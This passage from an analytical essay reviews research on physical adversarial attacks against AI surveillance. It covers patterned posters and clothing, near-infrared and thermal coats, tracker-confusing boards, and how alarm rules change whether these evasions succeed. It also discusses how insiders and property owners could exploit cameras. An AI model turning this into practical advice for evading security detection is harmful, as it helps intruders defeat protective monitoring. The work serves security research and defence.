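A poster that suppresses every detection nearby hides other people as well as the attacker. A detector that reports nobody looks normal in an empty warehouse but not on a busy street. If an average of 30 people pass in ten minutes, independently of one another, the probability that nobody passes in that time is $e^{-30}$, less than one in a trillion. An operator who records the number of detections could notice the failure without knowing about adversarial patches. The poster might also stop a system from counting people in a dangerous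 crowd or detecting someone who has walked onto a railway line.

Property owners are better placed than passers-by to change what a camera sees in the background. A shopkeeper opposite a city camera can repaint a wall, install a large screen or put a sign on the pavement, and has an ordinary reason to do so. The owner also has time to try several designs and can leave the best in place for months. Because the camera and the wall are fixed, the design has to work from only one viewpoint, although people will still pass at different distances and in changing light.

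Owners often run the cameras on their own property and can switch them off or delete the footage, so control of the background matters most when one party controls the scene and another relies on the camera. For example, a landlord's wall may face a police camera, or an insurer may require a security firm to monitor a tenant's warehouse. The tenant can't edit the firm's footage but can decide where to put shelves, posters and screens.

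Insiders may have access to both the background and the lens. A shop assistant can move a display stand into view, and a technician can clean the lens or attach something to it, without attracting much attention. They could also use cruder methods, such as stacking boxes in front of the camera or leaving it pointing slightly too high. These methods require no knowledge of the detector, and they also hide the scene from a guard watching the screen. A pattern aimed only at the software does not hide the scene from the guard. An insider might still prefer the pattern if the operator regularly checks that the camera has a clear view but relies on software to notice people. Even then, the insider would need to know which detector the software uses, or accept that the pattern may work no better than an ordinary busy poster.

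## Cameras that follow people over time and see in infrared

A camera that records 25 frames a second captures 250 images of a person who takes ten seconds to walk past. Most studies of patterned clothing and posters counted errors in each image separately. A surveillance system usually combines many images before it alerts anyone, and at night it may record infrared instead of visible light. In their survey of this research, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that robustness "cannot be judged reliably from isolated per-frame benchmarks alone".

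### From detections to an alarm

A program called a multi-object tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into tracks. Each track has an identity number that should stay with one person. A common design repeats four steps for every frame:

1. The detector marks the people in the new frame.
2. For each existing track, the tracker predicts from the person's recent movement where their box should now be.
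3. It measures how much each predicted box overlaps with each new one.
4. It assigns the identity numbers so that the total overlap is as large as possible. A box left without a number can start a new track.

The usual measure of overlap between two boxes $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The intersection over union of two boxes is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Because the tracker predicts each person's position, it can often continue a track after the detector misses someone for a frame or two. The tracker ByteTrack also matches boxes to which the detector assigns low confidence, which helps it follow people who are blurred or partly hidden. A pattern that lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 might therefore remove a person from the list of detections without ending their track.

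The system then applies a rule for when to sound an alarm, such as at the first detection in a forbidden area, after several detections, or when one track has lasted for a minute. Acting on a single detection can cause too many false alarms. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a person once in 10,000 frames, a camera that records 25 frames a second will cause a false alarm about every seven minutes.

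### The same pattern under two alarm rules

Suppose that a pattern hides its wearer in 90 per cent of frames, and that the camera records 50 frames of them. If the outcome in each frame is independent of the others, the probability that the detector never finds the wearer is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 per cent. An alarm that needs only one detection will almost certainly go off. If the alarm needs ten detections within the 50 frames, the wearer escapes with nine or fewer:

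$$\sum_{j=0}^{9} \binom{50}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,50-j} \approx 0.975$$

The wearer then escapes about 97.5 per cent of the time, because the detector finds them in only five frames on average.

Real frames are not independent. Two frames taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart show nearly the same pose, distance and light, so a pattern that fails in one will probably fail in the next. A simple way to model this is to divide the 50 frames into equal groups and assume that the pattern either works or fails throughout each group.

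| Frames in each group | No detection at all | Fewer than ten detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Correlation helps the wearer against the stricter rule because the failures bunch together, so more walks have none. Against the ten-detection rule, it hurts the wearer at first. With groups of ten, a single failure produces all ten detections, so the two rules give the same result. Larger groups improve the wearer's chances again because the pattern has fewer opportunities to fail.

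Failures may also occur at a predictable point, such as where a path turns and the camera sees the wearer from the side. Suppose the pattern fails in ten of 100 frames, a success rate of 90 per cent. If the failures are evenly spaced, any 50 consecutive frames contain five of them, too few to trigger the ten-detection alarm. If all ten occur at the turn, the alarm sounds, even though the success rate is the same.

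### Breaking a track

An attacker can also interfere with the tracker while still being detected. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a printed pattern for this purpose in *PapMOT* and describe it as the first physical attack on multi-object tracking. The attacker carries a 50 cm × 50 cm board that leaves the face visible.

The pattern makes the detector report a second, false box that overlaps heavily with the wearer's own. For example, suppose all boxes are 60 pixels wide and 160 high, the wearer's real box is 6 pixels to one side of the predicted position, and the false box is 3 pixels away. The overlap with the prediction is 0.82 for the real box and 0.90 for the false one, so the tracker gives the old identity number to the false box and a new number to the real one.

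The team computed the pattern with three goals: to make the false box match the real one, to lower the detector's confidence in the real one, and to keep the colours smooth enough to print. It measured identity errors with the identity obfuscation rate,

$$\text{IOR} = \frac{D_s}{N / T}$$

where $D_s$ is the number of identity switches in a video, $N$ is the number of frames and $T$ is the number of consecutive frames under attack. The team treats $N/T$ as the largest possible number of switches. In a video of 600 frames with $T = 30$, the maximum is 20, so 15 switches would give a rate of 75 per cent. The measure doesn't show how long each wrong number lasted or whether the tracker later recovered the right one.

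The following rates come from digital tests on ByteTrack with one collection of pedestrian videos.

| Pattern | Identity obfuscation rate |
|---|---|
| Cardboard square, 2019 | 7.4% |
| Full-garment texture, 2022 | 6.0% |
| PapMOT without the goal of matching boxes | 7.2% |
| PapMOT | 79.5% |

Patterns designed to hide people from a detector therefore caused few identity switches, even though the 2019 pattern badly damaged the tracker's overall accuracy. Nearly all of PapMOT's advantage in causing switches came from the false box.

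The team's best result, 79.5 per cent, came from the same collection of videos it had used to design the pattern. On three other collections, the rate fell to between 38.8 and 65.9 per cent. The team also attacked half of the boxes in the videos, roughly as if every second person were carrying a board. FairMOT, a tracker that also compares people's appearance, had a rate of 46.2 per cent on the videos that gave 79.5 per cent for ByteTrack. Comparing appearance may have lowered the rate, but the two trackers also use different detectors.

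The evidence from real scenes is thinner, since Long and colleagues showed example scenes but gave no success rate. They designed patterns for FairMOT and filmed them with ByteTrack running, so the attack didn't depend on access to the tracker under test. In one scene, the wearer's identity number changed within 30 frames. In another, two people crossed and the tracker gave the wearer two numbers. In a third, a person who walked behind a stationary patterned board received a new number. Plain white and black boards and an ordinary picture of the same size did not disturb the tracker.

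The three patterns worked at distances of 0.8 to 4.1 metres. The team concluded that the board generally had to be within 15 degrees of facing the camera, although one pattern worked up to 30 degrees. These limits would be easier to meet in a corridor than on a street.

A broken track may matter more than a missed frame because the tracker can bridge a short gap but may not recover from a wrong identity. A loitering alarm might need one track to last 60 seconds, or 1,500 frames at 25 frames a second. If the wearer's identity number changed every 30 frames, no track would last longer than 1.2 seconds, and the alarm would not go off. The detector could still find the wearer in every frame, so a test of the detector alone would count the attack as a complete failure. A guard who searched the recording by identity number might also follow the wrong person.

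Under a simpler rule that raises an alarm for any person, the same attack would make an intruder in an empty warehouse more likely to set off the alarm, because the false box is an extra detection. An attacker therefore needs to know the alarm rule before choosing between hiding from the detector and confusing the tracker.

### Night cameras with their own lamps

Many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared after dark and light the scene with lamps around the lens. In this light, dyed fabrics look much alike, and printed designs tend to disappear. A shirt whose printed colours hide its wearer by day may therefore look plain on the same camera at night.

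Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, designed clothing to fool the human detectors used with these cameras. The clothing has patches that look very bright or very dark under the camera's infrared light but blend in with dark clothes to the human eye. As with the infrared attacks on face recognition, bystanders may see nothing unusual. The team supports this with photographs but did not ask observers.

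The team didn't need to know the detector's internals to find the pattern, but it needed the detector's confidence scores for many computer-generated trial images. A street camera doesn't return those scores.

The team then photographed people wearing the pattern and ran YOLOv5 on the photos. The table compares the designed pattern with clothing that looked bright all over.

| Distance | People detected in ordinary clothes | Detections lost, all bright | Detections lost, designed pattern |
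|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 32.64% | 76.22% |
| 4 m | 98.78% | 33.65% | 91.20% |
| 5 m | 96.30% | 28.27% | 96.36% |

The designed pattern worked better as the distance increased, whereas printed patterns for daytime cameras usually get weaker. At close range, the dark areas no longer looked fully dark, and the wearer's head, hands and feet were easier to see. Niu and colleagues consider the improvement with distance good for the attacker, because surveillance cameras usually hang some distance away. But they give no results beyond 5 metres, and at some distance the pattern must appear too small to work. They took pictures from all around the wearer but don't report separate results for each angle.

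The attack worked better with real clothes than in simulation. Against the same standard version of YOLOv5, the simulated patterns removed only 46.64 or 56.23 per cent of detections, depending on whether they covered the hands and feet. The team doesn't explain the difference, but the simulation included many more poses and camera positions, which may have made it the harder test.

Another simulated result suggests that operators who train a detector specially for night use can make it easier to fool. Niu and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on near-infrared videos of 13 people. A random pattern then removed 79.80 per cent of detections, compared with 12.88 per cent for the standard version. They attribute this to the lack of variety in near-infrared pictures of clothing. The small number of people in the training videos may also have contributed, so a detector trained on thousands of people might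 be less fragile.

They suggest adding the patterns to the detector's training images or moving the lamps away from the lens. Moving the lamps would remove the bright areas the attack depends on, but the equipment would take up more space and objects would block more of the light. They didn't test either defence.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat a body gives off and needs no lamp. It doesn't record colours, so an attacker has to change the pattern of heat that the camera records. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports an attack on pedestrian detection that is worn on the body and remained effective at angles up to 60 degrees from the front.

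In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the range of viewing angles to a full 360 degrees. Their attacker wears a coat that looks ordinary but shows a computed pattern to a thermal camera. The team designed the pattern with white-box access to YOLOv9, which they had retrained on thermal images.

Eight volunteers took part in the tests. In the main test, volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors. The team extracted 6,000 images from the videos, 2,000 for each type of coat.

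| Coat | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random thermal pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed thermal pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |

At 5 metres, the computed coat hid its wearer in more than 77 per cent of images at every angle tested, though it worked better from the front and back than from the side. For a wearer facing the camera, the success rate stayed above 78 per cent from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. In fog, which barely blurred the thermal picture, the success rate was 74.58 per cent. The team expects the coat to do worse in air above about 30 degrees Celsius, when its pattern stands out less.

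Posture had a larger effect. Standing volunteers evaded detection in 81.06 per cent of images with their arms hanging down but only 60.79 per cent with their arms crossed, which covered part of the pattern. A bag or another person could presumably also cover part of the pattern.

The coat was much less effective on detectors that the team had not used to design it. On six of them, it hid the wearer in 19 to 50 per cent of physical tests. A second coat, designed for three detectors at once, raised these rates to between 57 and 68 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's model therefore has a better chance with such a coat than with the 2025 printed patterns, which did so poorly on unfamiliar detectors that Bagley and colleagues did not report the results.

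Zhu and colleagues also tested nine defences in simulation. The best, which added attacked images to the training data, lowered the attack's success rate from 86.38 to 75.10 per cent. They limited attacked images to a tenth of the training data because a larger share reduced the detector's precision on ordinary images by more than ten per cent.

### Visible and thermal cameras together

Adding a second sensor protects a site only if the alarm rule uses it well. Suppose an attack fools the visible camera in 80 per cent of frames and the thermal camera in 80 per cent, independently. If either camera alone can raise the alarm, the attacker stays hidden in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$ per cent of frames. If both must detect the attacker, the figure is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 96$ per cent. To reduce false alarms, an operator may require both cameras to agree, but this makes evasion easier than with one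 camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the cameras as a warning sign.

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if the detector misses the person in both the visible-light and infrared images. The attacker wears patches whose outlines show up on both cameras. Designing the patches uses the detector's confidence scores but not its internals. Adding up the attack's progress on the two cameras gave a simulated success rate of only 50.83 per cent, because the search concentrated on whichever camera was easier to fool. Balancing progress between the two raised the rate to 73.33 per cent.

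For the physical tests, a person stood or sat in front of the cameras for 20 seconds, producing about 200 frames per condition. The detector was YOLOv3 with a threshold of 0.7.

| Condition | Missed by both cameras |
|---|---|
| Facing the cameras, 4 m, indoors | 73.5% |
| Turned 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| 6 m | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

The subject moved no more than about 5 degrees during each recording, so the 200 frames are very similar and provide much less evidence than 200 separate encounters would. A version designed for several angles did better when the wearer turned.

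The patches are always visible to people nearby. Long, Jiang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PapMOT, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a pattern meant to fool both visible-light and infrared cameras (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2025). The pattern takes up to 50 seconds to appear. An attacker could walk past a guard in what looks like an ordinary black shirt and activate the pattern once inside, but might not have time to react to a camera noticed at the last moment.

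The researchers filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. They report that both detectors missed the wearer at up to 30 metres and within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, only the thermal detector still missed the wearer. They illustrate these limits with example pictures but give no counts. In the abstract, they claim a success rate above 80 per cent in real surveillance environments, but the detailed figures come from digital tests. In those tests, the pattern hid people from four thermal detectors in 80.2 to 88.6 per cent of cases on one collection of images, but from the visible-light versions of those detectors in only 38.4 to 54.4 per cent on another. The visible half of the attack is therefore much weaker, and an alarm that responds to either camera would probably catch most wearers.

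The 30 metres are also hard to compare with the thermal coat's 8 metres, because the number of pixels a pattern covers depends on the lens and sensor as well as the distance. Dela Cruz and colleagues also list *CDUPatch* (2025) among the attacks on visible and thermal surveillance. Its physical tests reached 100 metres, but with large patterns on vehicle roofs filmed from drones, so they provide no evidence about pedestrians.

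### What a single-frame success rate can predict

The published rates could lead to different results in practice under the ten-detection rule. The table applies the rule to three of the physical experiments, assuming 50 independent frames.

| Attack and condition | Missed per frame | No detection in 50 frames | Fewer than ten detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared, 3 m | 76.22% | Under 0.01% | 22% |
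| Near-infrared, 4 m | 91.20% | 1.0% | 99% |
| Near-infrared, 5 m | 96.36% | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| Thermal coat, indoors | 80.11% | Under 0.01% | 45% |
| Visible and thermal, facing the cameras | 73.5% | Under 0.01% | 11% |

Moving from 3 to 4 metres away raises the near-infrared pattern's success rate per frame by only 15 percentage points, but it raises the wearer's chance of escaping the alarm from about one in five to near certainty. Someone walking towards the camera could therefore go unnoticed at first and set off the alarm a few steps later. The actual chances would differ because real frames are correlated. The results reported for the three experiments don't show how the misses were distributed over time.

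Dela Cruz and colleagues are therefore right that a success rate per frame doesn't show how well an attack would work against a whole system. They describe five stages of testing, from digital images to several sensors, and observe that few papers cover them all. Yan and colleagues ran 20 separate trials of their 2026 pedestrian pattern at each combination of distance and angle. Even 20 successes would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a pattern that fails in one frame out of seven. Over a walk of 50 frames, such a pattern would fail about seven times.

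The opposing argument is that one missed detection can be enough if the system judges each frame alone. This is true when only one image counts, as when a motion sensor triggers a single photograph. It is nearly true when a system saves computing power by analysing one frame every five seconds. Someone who crosses the scene in time to appear in only three analysed frames has to evade detection in just those three, and a pattern that works on 90 per cent of frames will work on all three in about 73 per cent of crossings.

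If a system judges each frame of continuous video separately and any detection raises the alarm, an attacker must evade detection in every frame. If the alarm instead requires consecutive detections, a single missed frame helps the attacker because it resets the count. A pattern that hides its wearer in only 20 per cent of frames would leave an 11 per cent chance of detection in all ten frames of a given ten-frame run, if the frames were independent. An operator can remove this weakness by counting detections within a period instead of requiring an unbroken run.

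So the rate per frame is useful to an operator who also knows the alarm rule and how failures cluster. An attacker on the street can seldom find out the rule. They could learn something about it by walking through the scene and watching for a response, but each test would put them on camera.

### Evidence of use outside research

None of these studies documents anyone using such a pattern to evade a working surveillance system. The people in the experiments were researchers or volunteers, and the researchers ran the detection and tracking models themselves.

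In their paper on the heat-activated shirt, Long and colleagues write that privacy advocates increasingly wear adversarial patterns as "anti-surveillance fashion", citing two research papers and the websites of two clothing projects. These sources suggest that the clothes exist outside laboratories, but not that they have hidden anyone from an operator's cameras. By contrast, ID.me recorded tens of thousands of attempts to cheat its identity checks.

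A lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Unlike a failed identity check, which leaves a record, a missed person may give the operator no reason to look at the footage. Even if a theft later prompted a review, a coat with a pattern visible only to thermal cameras could look like ordinary clothing on any visible-light camera nearby.
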